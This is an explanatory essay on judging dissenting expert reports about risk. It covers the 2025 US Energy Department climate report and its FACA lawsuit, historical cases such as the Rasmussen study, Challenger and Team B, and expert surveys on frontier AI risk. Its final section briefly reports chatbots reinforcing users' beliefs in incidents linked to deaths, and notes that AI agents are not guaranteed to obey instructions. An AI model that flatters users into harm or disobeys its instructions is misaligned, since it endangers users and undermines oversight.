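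Later court rules made the expert's duty to the court override any duty to whoever pays them. Where specialists disagree, the expert must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for their own view. A lay reader can check a dissenting report against many of these requirements. A report that omits the best evidence against its conclusion would fail that check, even if all its facts were correct.

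The duties don't guarantee a correct result. The Court of Appeal broadly approved Cresswell's list but overturned his verdict for the owners. The duties also don't stop a party from consulting several honest experts and calling the one who agrees with it, much as a sponsor might publish one favourable report out of five. English judges have a partial remedy. When a party needs permission to replace its expert, they can make it hand over the first expert's report.

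## How was the US government's dissenting climate report of 2025 made and judged?

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the authority to limit emissions from cars and other sources. In March 2025 its new administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that the agency would reconsider this endangerment finding. Later that month the energy secretary, Chris Wright, recruited five people to write a report on climate science.

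Three of the five study the climate or the atmosphere: John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, and Judith Curry, formerly of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Steven Koonin is a physicist who had been chief scientist at the oil company BP and an official in the Obama administration. Ross McKitrick is the economist who had attacked the hockey stick graph. All five had questioned the consensus that climate change poses severe risks, as Lisa Friedman reported in *The New York Times*.

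The Department of Energy's Climate Working Group began work in early April and gave the public no notice of its meetings. EPA officials used its draft of 27 May to prepare their proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. The department published the report on 29 July, at the same time as the EPA released its proposal. Waldman (2026), in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, counted at least 16 citations of the report in the proposal.

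### What the report claimed and how specialists answered

The authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that other assessments exaggerate the danger. Their main claims appear in a draft dated 15 July, which Koonin attached to an email to his co-authors (Koonin 2025, *Responses to DOE reviewers*).

The report argued that climate models "offer little guidance" on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, because they predict average surface warming of 1.8°C to 5.7°C if the amount in the atmosphere doubles. It favored estimates based on measurements, which it put at 1.8°C to 2.7°C. Waldman reported that a scientist who reviewed the draft for the Energy Department called its criticism of the models an "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". Even if the lower range is right, it implies considerable warming as emissions continue. The danger would be smaller, but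 that wouldn't show that the EPA was wrong to find one.

The authors also wrote that US tide gauges, taken together, show "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise. A department reviewer called this misleading. Such disputes often depend on which years each side includes. Christy (2025), in *NYTimes on warming*, an email to colleagues, made the same point about temperature. His university's satellite record shows warming of 0.36°C per decade from 2010, but only 0.17°C per decade from 1998.

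The dissenting report argued that extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster and so raises agricultural productivity. A department reviewer thought it misleading to mention this benefit without the drawbacks of climate change. The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) reports that heat and extreme rainfall increasingly affect crop yields in the southeastern United States and that drought is getting worse in western farming areas, even though better technology has raised total production. Both reports could be right about the effects they describe, but the EPA had to judge the overall effect on public welfare, which requires weighing the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

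Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University organised the longest reply, a 459-page review by more than 85 contributors. They called the report biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). In The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025), Kopp said that scientists produced the review in less than a month, after it became clear that the department would not arrange a peer review.

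The review is weaker testimony than its number of contributors suggests, because most were academics who could be expected to object, and Kopp had already accused the department of misrepresenting his research. The economist Richard Tol's participation is more informative than the others', because the authors had expected his support. Tol told Curry that the report was "Not your best work", and Spencer replied that he had thought Tol was on "our side", according to DeSmog's *Trump EPA Abandons Climate Working Group Report in Endangerment Finding Repeal* (2026). Tol then joined the review.

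In *Science is Not Team Sport*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. praised the reviewers for a substantive reply but thought the two documents together showed "how not to do scientific assessment". Department officials had told him about the project in June and sworn him to secrecy, so he was not a complete outsider.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their report on 17 September. They concluded that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute" and that the 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time". The EPA's proposal had prompted their study, so it too was a response to the political dispute. But the National Academies paid for it from their own endowments, chose unpaid members for their expertise and had the report peer reviewed. They also asked the public for evidence, and more than 200 people and organisations responded,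 according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*. Of the three documents, this report gives lay readers the best reason to trust claims they can't check.

### What FACA requires and how the lawsuit went

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions, as The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda* explains. When an agency sets up a committee of outsiders to advise it, the members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints. The committee must announce its meetings, let the public attend, and make its drafts, minutes and working papers available. The agency must ensure that neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest improperly influences their advice.

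On 12 August 2025 two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued both agencies. They said the Climate Working Group had met in secret and none of its members agreed with the scientific majority, according to S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). They asked the court to stop the agencies from using the report. The Energy Department disbanded the group soon after and argued this made the case moot.

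The department also argued that FACA didn't apply, because the law exempts people whom officials assemble merely to "exchange facts or information". Judge William Young rejected this on 17 September. Young (2025), in *Order*, compared two earlier cases. The exemption had covered people the White House invited to exchange views with officials, with a new set invited every two weeks. It had not covered a group the Forest Service assembled solely to draft an ecological assessment. Young thought the climate group was more like the Forest Service's. He also wrote that calling the climate report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry", because it ended by recommending a different approach to climate policy.

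Young refused an immediate injunction because the campaigners could still challenge any final rule that relied on the report. *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* (Clark, 2025) reports that in December the government's lawyer, John Halloran, said, "We are not contesting the merits of the FACA case against DOE." The plaintiffs said this conceded liability, but Halloran said he had no concessions to present. Young ordered the department to hand over the group's records.

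On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the violations were "now established as a matter of law". The Energy Department had not denied failing to hold open meetings or to assemble a balance of viewpoints, according to Friedman. Young dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw "no persuasive evidence" that it broke this law. He also refused to bar the Energy Department from using the report or keeping it online. Releasing the records had remedied the harm to the plaintiffs, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

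Young ruled that the department broke the law on advisory committees. He did not rule on sea levels, crops or climate models, since the legal question did not require it.

### What the emails show

The plaintiffs later put more than 100,000 pages of the group's records online. Environmental Defense Fund (2026), a submission to the EPA, quotes many of the emails and adds the plaintiffs' own interpretation.

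Travis Fisher coordinated the work. The department had hired him from the Cato Institute, a think tank that has opposed climate regulations. On 19 April he told the authors that their "exact charge" was to update the science "relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination", and that the EPA wanted the report to be "DOE-branded". In an email that month, Spencer hoped their work would provide "reasonable scientific doubt" and "call into question" the EPA's original reasoning. He also wrote that the lawyers apparently believed they could win without the science.

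The Environmental Defense Fund infers that all the members aimed to cast doubt on the finding, but Spencer's email is good evidence only of what he wanted. One of his colleagues was reluctant to tailor the report too closely to the finding, and several wanted to publish before the EPA acted because the report might otherwise look "politicized".

On 24 April Fisher told the group by email that the EPA would "wait for this work and include it in its rulemaking". This contradicts Spencer's later statement to Waldman that the authors "were kept in the dark about how our report would be used". The report was also poorly suited to that rulemaking. When one author suggested a title that mentioned risks to human health and welfare, another replied that "we hardly talk about health or welfare in the report".

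Fisher's emails also contain the best evidence that the authors were free to write what they liked. He promised to do everything he could to "preserve every word" and told them they would have to compromise only with one another. The authors had made it a condition that no government official would have editorial oversight, and in their preface they said the government had respected this. But Wright and his deputy sent comments on the draft in May, which the Environmental Defense Fund says the group "apparently incorporated". In his foreword, Wright wrote that he had challenged the findings but "exerted no control over their conclusions".

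In July a department official asked the authors not to move any material to a different page, because the EPA's proposal cited the report by page number. The plaintiffs present this as a restriction on revising the report. The official did allow corrections that left everything on the same page, but it would have been hard to add something important that a reviewer found missing.

The authors first met on 11 April and had a deadline of 28 May. Some of them reused material they had written for other projects. One suggested a note to readers along the lines of "We may have missed something ... we'll fix it later". In the preface they acknowledged that they could not cover every topic and said they had chosen ones that recent assessments downplayed or left out. That is reasonable for a critique, but Wright wrote in his foreword that he had asked for a summary of "the current state of climate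 science", and a summary can't leave out the evidence that other assessments emphasise.

### How the department reviewed the draft

On Saturday 19 July, Fisher emailed Christy and the other authors to say that eight scientists from the department and its national laboratories had the draft. He had asked the reviewers to finish by the end of Monday. After reading the first reviewer's comments, he wrote that "it's my hunch that most comments will be rejected". He called the written record of the review "partly a CYA exercise", meaning it was partly meant to protect the officials from criticism. The authors would keep "the ultimate pen", or final say over the text.

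Phil Duffy, a climate scientist who worked in the Biden White House, examined a spreadsheet of the comments and replies. In *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy* (Duffy, 2026), he counted 29 places where reviewers had described the text as misleading. The report's authors changed nine and left 20 alone. Authors can reasonably reject bad comments, so this count doesn't show that the reviewers were right. McKitrick told Waldman that the authors had gone through every comment carefully and revised the draft, and that they had enough time to do so.

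Duffy objected that the reviewers were not independent because they answered to Wright. That is a good reason to discount any praise they gave, but it makes their criticism more credible. A department scientist has little to gain by telling Wright that his foreword is "hypocritical", as one reviewer did.

In a *Wall Street Journal* article, Koonin described the document as "peer-reviewed" and "free from political influence". But before publication, one of the authors had written that "we aren't claiming any status as an official peer reviewed government report". In August, when the group was considering publishing the version the reviewers had seen, Koonin worried that it might reveal "too much of how the sausage was made".

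### How well does the defence hold up?

Wright said he had chosen the authors for their "rigor, honesty, and willingness to elevate the debate", and that he did not always agree with them. Christy, Curry and Spencer would rank well above most climate dissenters on Anderson's scale of expertise, and McKitrick's economics is relevant to the chapters on the cost of warming. The complaint about selection holds despite these credentials, because Wright could have put the same five people on a panel with specialists who disagreed with them, as FACA required.

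The department also pointed out that it had invited public comment. It called the July report a draft and accepted criticism from anyone until early September. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, complained of "a lot of whining and posturing" from climate scientists and professional societies, and very little serious criticism. The 459-page review is a serious answer to that complaint. A bigger problem is that the EPA had used the May draft in its proposal before the public saw anything. The department disbanded the group in September, leaving no official panel to revise the report in response to the comments.

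Some of the report's authors believed that established bodies exclude people like them. Curry accused atmospheric scientists of "consensus enforcement" and suggested that American Meteorological Society journals might be biased against dissenters. One author argued in an email that the National Academies draw their experts from universities and government agencies, where almost everyone leans to the left. If so, those experts might share some errors. This concern is fair, but it supports choosing a mixed panel, whereas Wright replaced one supposed imbalance with another.

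The exclusion claim is weaker for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which lets any expert comment on its first drafts and publishes its replies. Spencer told Waldman it would be hypocritical to criticise the US report as a tool of government, because governments use the panel's reports in the same way. He is right that a government's use of a report doesn't discredit it, but a more important difference between the two is that no single minister picks the panel's authors.

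After the ruling, the department's spokesman, Ben Dietderich, said the activists had "sought to silence scientists" who merely pointed out that climate science is "far from settled". The accusation has some basis, since the plaintiffs asked Young to erase the report from the public record. But he refused, and FACA does not prevent the five authors from publishing their views or advising the government as members of a balanced committee.

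### Did the final rule rely on the report?

The EPA abandoned the report when it repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, according to DeSmog. In April 2025 a department official had told the report's authors that the plan was to argue for repeal on both legal and scientific grounds, but the agency ended up not needing the report's version of the scientific argument.

This doesn't show that the EPA thought the report was wrong, since the agency may have wanted a rule that did not depend on the work of an unlawful committee. But this does mean the courts may decide whether the repeal stands without ruling on the report's scientific claims.

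### Scoring the report on the three tests

The report fails the test of independence from its sponsor. Wright chose five people whose public positions made their general conclusion predictable, and officials gave them a question tied to a policy the officials were trying to carry out. The five may have believed everything they wrote, but the imaginary hand-picked panel might have too, and its report was still very weak evidence.

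The report partly passes the test of disclosure. It named its authors and sponsor, and its preface gave the deadline. Readers could easily find out that Koonin had worked for BP and that McKitrick was a senior fellow at the Fraser Institute, which campaigns against climate regulations. But they could not see how closely officials had coordinated the work with the EPA until a court ordered the release of the emails. According to NOTUS, at least three political appointees had used personal email accounts for some of this work. In an email quoted by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Koonin reminded his co-authors that messages to department addresses "are subject to FOIA", the Freedom of Information Act.

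The report falls furthest short of its authors' claims on peer review. Qualified people read the draft and found problems, but they had about two days, they all worked for the sponsor or its laboratories, and the authors could overrule them without an independent editor checking the replies. The group also asked an AI tool to check the draft for accuracy and bias before publication, but that is no substitute for review by a specialist.

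Dessler drew a stronger conclusion from the report's weaknesses. In an interview republished by NationofChange (2026), he called its authors "the cream of the crop of climate contrarians". He argued that the report must therefore be the best case against mainstream science, and that mainstream science must be strong if the best case against it was so poor. But the five authors had only seven weeks and reused old material, so they may not have produced the best case they could. The report's flaws are only weak evidence about what a better-organised group of dissenters could have written.

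Nor do the flaws in the procedure refute any particular claim. To test the one about tide gauges, a statistician could fit a curve to the height of the sea over time:

h(t) = a + bt + ct².

Here b is the rate of rise at the start of the record, and c is positive if the rise is speeding up. Land that sinks at a steady rate changes b but not c, so it can't create or hide an acceleration. The statistician would check whether c is larger than chance variation could explain, and whether the result depends on the starting year. She would get the same result whether or not Wright's committee had met in public. A reader who can't do this calculation, or find someone who has done it, should give very little weight to the report's claim about acceleration.

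## Which past dissents about risk were right, and could it be seen at the time?

It may take decades to find out how much of the 2025 climate report was right. The five disputes about risk below are old enough that we can compare what readers could see at the time with what people learned later.

### The Rasmussen report on reactor safety

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of how likely serious reactor accidents were. It wanted to use the results to advise Congress on the law that limits the industry's liability. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, and a member of the commission's staff managed it day to day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

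Rasmussen's team had no accidents to count, because no American reactor of the kind they studied had melted its core. Instead, they traced what could follow from an initial failure (an event tree) and worked backwards from the failure of each safety system to its possible causes (a fault tree). They combined failure rates for pumps, valves and operators and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. In their summary, they wrote that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

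The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission with his misgivings. The commission then paid for a review by seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. It chose critics of the study, defenders and people who had taken no part in the dispute.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method Rasmussen's team used to estimate the probability of a core melt, but were certain that the stated range of error was much too narrow. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, because the team had probably overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and probably understated it by badly handling common-cause failures,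 in which one event, such as a fire, disables several systems at once.

That is a different finding from saying that the risk estimate was too low. Suppose Rasmussen's factor of five was meant to capture the true rate 90% of the time, so that it lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per year. If the factor should have been 20, the range would run from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,000, but the middle estimate would still be 1 in 20,000. (The 20 is only an illustration, because Lewis and colleagues declined to give a figure.)

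A wider range still matters to anyone deciding how many reactors to build. If the uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), widening the factor from five to 20 raises the average of the possible rates from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 3,800. The average rises because the high possibilities increase it more than the low ones reduce it.

The commission accepted the findings in January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Ten weeks later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. If American reactors had run for a total of 500 years by then, the chance of at least one core melt was about 2.5% at Rasmussen's rate and about 22% at a rate ten times higher. So the accident favours the higher rate by about nine to one, though a single accident can't settle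 which rate is right.

Rasmussen's team also got important things right. They had identified small leaks of coolant and human error as major sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission was neglecting these problems. Rasmussen's team had also expected most core melts to release very little radiation, and very little escaped in the accident.

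Specialists could see the weaknesses early. Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, said that Lewis's group had found little that its own 1975 reviews had missed. When an industry body and a campaign group both criticise a study, bias is a less likely explanation. The two groups still disagreed about the size of the risk. EPRI argued that the study's numbers were at most four times too optimistic and were probably too pessimistic.

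### Feynman and the Challenger inquiry

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, including the physicist Richard Feynman, who had no stake in the shuttle programme. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA managers the lower ones. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

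Feynman discovered the gap by questioning engineers. At one NASA centre, as he later recalled, he asked three engineers and their manager to write down the probability that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers put it at between about 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that nobody could quantify it, but said 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. The engineers wrote their answers separately, so they could not simply defer to their boss or to one another.

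Feynman also compared the managers' figure with the record of earlier rocket flights. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 4%. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable.

The managers had also misread a warning. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the depth that would cause failure. The managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. He compared the managers' confidence to that of a Russian roulette player who has survived the first shot, as Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts.

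The night before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares these warnings with those about AI, answers the objection that the engineers had objective probabilities to rely on. It points out that they had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgments. The engineers' warning was a statement against interest, since their employer's main customer wanted to launch. But they gave it in a private conference call, so the public could not have weighed it.

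Feynman wrote his appendix after Challenger was lost, so that loss is not a fair test of the figures in it. NASA then flew the shuttle 110 more times and lost one more, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 110 flights is about 67% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, but only about 0.1% at management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The loss of Columbia therefore favours the engineers' figure by about 600 to 1.

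### Team B

In the mid-1970s, US intelligence agencies produced secret joint reports on Soviet nuclear forces, called National Intelligence Estimates. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers thought these reports understated the Soviet threat. In 1976 George Bush, the director of central intelligence, let three groups of outsiders examine the same secret data. Two of these "B Teams" studied technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is usually what people mean by "Team B".

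Pipes's team acknowledged in the introduction to its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They had twelve weeks, which they called insufficient. They concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

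The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) criticised the choice of Pipes's team because it "predetermined" the outcome, but praised the technical teams. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed with the criticism because he thought people who want to challenge a consensus should choose experts who doubt it. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had not tried to find out which side's estimates were correct, and argued that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without considering its accuracy.

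Both senators had a point. A panel of doubters may find arguments that others have missed, and Wallop listed several occasions when earlier estimates had understated the Soviet build-up. But Pipes's team was hand-picked, so its members' agreement was hardly evidence that they were right.

Soviet records later made it possible to do what Wallop wanted. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used them to check how accurate Soviet missiles were. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land, so a smaller radius means a more dangerous missile.

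| Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads | US estimate before Team B | Later US estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, deployed from the mid-1970s | 470 m | About 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 280 m, expected in the early 1980s | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

One of the technical teams had argued that the first missiles were more accurate than the agencies believed. The agencies already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and after the challenge their estimates moved further from the truth. The Senate committee had judged the technical teams' work constructive, so a good exchange of arguments did not guarantee an accurate answer.

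Podvig also found that the Soviet Union had concentrated on missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate, which counts against Pipes's conclusion about its intentions. He relied heavily on the papers of one Soviet adviser, but interviews with senior Soviet officers after the Cold War supported his finding. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, judged that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*. He was not neutral, because he had disputed the alarming view of Soviet forces at the time. Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy, whose *From the Archives* (2025) reprints extracts from the report and argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist in US intelligence.

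### Berkeley Earth

By 2010 several official bodies, including NASA, had published records showing that the world's land surface was warming. Critics thought growing cities, badly placed thermometers or the choice of weather stations might have exaggerated the trend. One critic was Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had accepted McIntyre and McKitrick's attack on the hockey stick graph. He started the Berkeley Earth project to check the records himself.

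Muller chose the team, which included Judith Curry, who later co-wrote the 2025 climate report. A foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch gave about $150,000 of the project's roughly $620,000 in initial funding. Koch's foundations also supported opponents of climate policy. The team said that donors had no control over its methods or results.

Berkeley Earth used records from about 39,000 weather stations, more than five times as many as earlier groups. Where a station seemed to have moved or changed its instruments, the team split the record in two instead of adjusting it by hand. To test whether city heat had inflated the warming trend, they compared very rural stations with the full set. They also compared stations that critics had rated as poor with better ones. Neither city heat nor poor stations made much difference to the trend. In October 2011 the team reported that the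 land had warmed by about 1°C since the mid-1950s, close to the official figures.

The team put its data and code online so other researchers could look for mistakes. McKitrick refereed one of the team's papers for a leading journal and recommended against publishing it. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had catalogued badly placed weather stations, had promised to accept the project's result even if it proved him wrong, but he rejected it when it came out.

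In 2012 Muller went further and said that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. He based this mainly on how well a simple curve, built from volcanic eruptions and carbon dioxide levels, matched the temperature record. Curry thought the analysis was too simple and declined to co-author the paper presenting it. Readers had less reason to rely on Muller's conclusion about the cause than on his temperature record, which he had tested against specific objections.

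Before the results came out, nobody could tell from the project's funding or Muller's opinions that it would confirm the warming, and many people expected the opposite. That made the result more informative than another confirmation from an official body would have been.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The European physics laboratory CERN built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at very high energies. A few people feared it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, four of whom worked there, to assess the danger, and in 2008 they concluded that there was none.

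The physicists mainly argued that cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions than the collider's for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Critics replied that black holes created by cosmic rays would fly straight through the planet, while some made by the collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists answered that very dense stars would have stopped even the fast ones, and that such stars still exist.

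In the United States, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, neither of them a particle physicist, sued to stop the collider. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without examining the experts. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson proposed ways for judges to do so in future cases. A judge can't check the physics, and almost everyone who can has a professional interest in the collider. Johnson therefore suggested that judges look at how the experts reached their conclusion, by asking whether the underlying theory is settled, how easily a mistake could have slipped through, whether the field discourages doubt, and what the experts stand to lose.

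A judge using this approach would have noticed that physicists had changed their argument. In 1999, experts assessing an earlier American collider said that it could not make black holes. Theorists then suggested that CERN's collider might. CERN's 2003 safety report said that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once, but nobody had observed such evaporation. Physicists added the argument from dense stars in 2008. A judge might distrust experts who kept their conclusion while changing their reasons, but these physicists had also taken criticism seriously and found an argument that depended less on untested theory.

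Johnson returned to the subject in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Physicists had not published a probability for a black-hole disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's five assessors, had said at a conference that it was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson objected that the chance of such an estimate being mistaken is far larger than the estimate itself.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this objection as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

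P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An expert who calculates the risk gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is 10⁻⁴⁰, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in a billion, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to eight expected deaths.

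The 1 in 1,000 and the one in a million are guesses, and even if the safety argument failed there might still be no reason to expect a disaster, so the formula does not show that the collider was dangerous. It does show that calculating P(X | A) more precisely is no help once that number is tiny. A second safety argument with different assumptions helps far more. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The same correction applies to experts who are nearly certain that a catastrophe will happen, because their arguments may be flawed too.

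The collider began operating at high energy in 2010, and its detectors have found no black holes. This does little to test the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure, because the world would have had a 99.9% chance of surviving even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000, and because nobody would have been left to observe a catastrophe.

### What readers could have seen

| Dissent | Who chose and paid the dissenters | Could outsiders check the reasoning at the time? | Outcome |
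|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis review | The regulator chose a mixed group | Mostly, though the study itself was hard to follow | Range of error too narrow; size of the risk still disputed |
| Feynman | The president appointed him | Yes, but only after the accident | Later losses fit the engineers' figure |
| Team B | Government advisers sought a known view | No, the data were secret | Main claims about missiles and intentions contradicted by Soviet records |
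| Berkeley Earth | Muller chose the team; donors were mixed | Yes, with public data and code | Confirmed the warming |
| Collider critics | They acted on their own | Physicists could, few others | No disaster, but a weak test |

Funding was a poor guide to who was right. The nuclear regulator paid for the Lewis group's review, which embarrassed it, and Koch's foundation helped pay for Muller's study, which supported climate scientists' findings. The way organisers chose the experts was a better guide. Readers could see from the first page of Team B's report that its members had been chosen for their pessimism. The Lewis group, by contrast, included people from both sides, and Muller's tests could have come out either way.

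Prestige wasn't much help either in telling which dissents were right. Team B had generals, ambassadors and professors, while Boisjoly was an engineer at a contractor. But Boisjoly knew the seals well and could point to damage on particular flights. Team B criticised the agencies for relying too much on hard data and gave more weight to Soviet military doctrine, which is more open to interpretation.

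Neither the dissenters who were more worried than officials nor those who were less worried were consistently right. Feynman was right that NASA's managers were underestimating the danger, but Team B was mostly wrong when it said the same of the intelligence agencies.

### Why five cases can't give a success rate

These cases are famous, and people tend to remember dissenters who turned out to be right. Suppose that 1,000 experts dissent and only 50 are right. If half of those who are right and 2% of those who are wrong become famous, there will be 25 famous dissenters who were right and 19 who were wrong. Someone who has heard only of the famous ones will think dissenters are right 57% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

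Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events ended. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Anyone who knows about Challenger will find Boisjoly's warning more convincing than a NASA manager would have on the night before the launch, after 24 shuttle flights had returned safely.

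To estimate how often dissenters are right, researchers would need to list dissenting assessments, including obscure ones, before anyone knew the outcomes, record how each panel was chosen, and then wait. For the rarest and most severe risks, they might never see enough outcomes to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

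## Is there an expert consensus on frontier AI risk, and how independent is it?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against outcomes, so people who want to know how dangerous frontier AI is often ask what most experts believe. Experts largely agree that today's AI systems cause harm and that nobody can guarantee how more capable ones will behave, but they disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is.

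### Five claims that people run together

"Experts are worried about AI" can mean that experts think present systems cause harm, that safeguards are unreliable, or that a catastrophe is plausible, likely, or near. Many experts think a catastrophe is plausible without thinking it likely, so a survey that supports one of these claims may provide little evidence for another.

Few people dispute that AI is already causing harm. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is circulating more often and that criminals use AI in cyberattacks. It also described severe mental health incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs. People who dismiss talk of extinction usually accept that such harms are real, and some complain that the talk distracts from them.

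Experts also broadly agree that current safeguards are unreliable. The panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will obey their instructions. Sceptics mostly dispute whether safeguards will still be unreliable when systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, for example, expects people to have AI assistants that screen out manipulation by hostile AI systems, much as spam filters screen email.

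Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in a United Nations press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and one who puts it at one in a thousand could both agree with that statement, so quoting it as a warning that catastrophe is likely overstates it.

The panel did not put a probability on catastrophe or a date. For those, people turn to surveys.

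### What 272 specialists said about the years to 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most alarming recent figures. They come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

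The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that those bodies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

On current trends, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With pragmatic efforts, both figures fell to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

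These numbers are easy to misread because "catastrophic" covered much more than extinction. A risk qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as a total surveillance state. Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial threshold in 2005. Saeri and colleagues originally set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An expert could therefore give a 15% chance of catastrophe while thinking mainly of cybercrime.

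The figures are also averages, so a minority of high estimates can pull them up. If 90 experts say 5% and ten say 80%, the average is 12.5%, well above what most of them said. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes.

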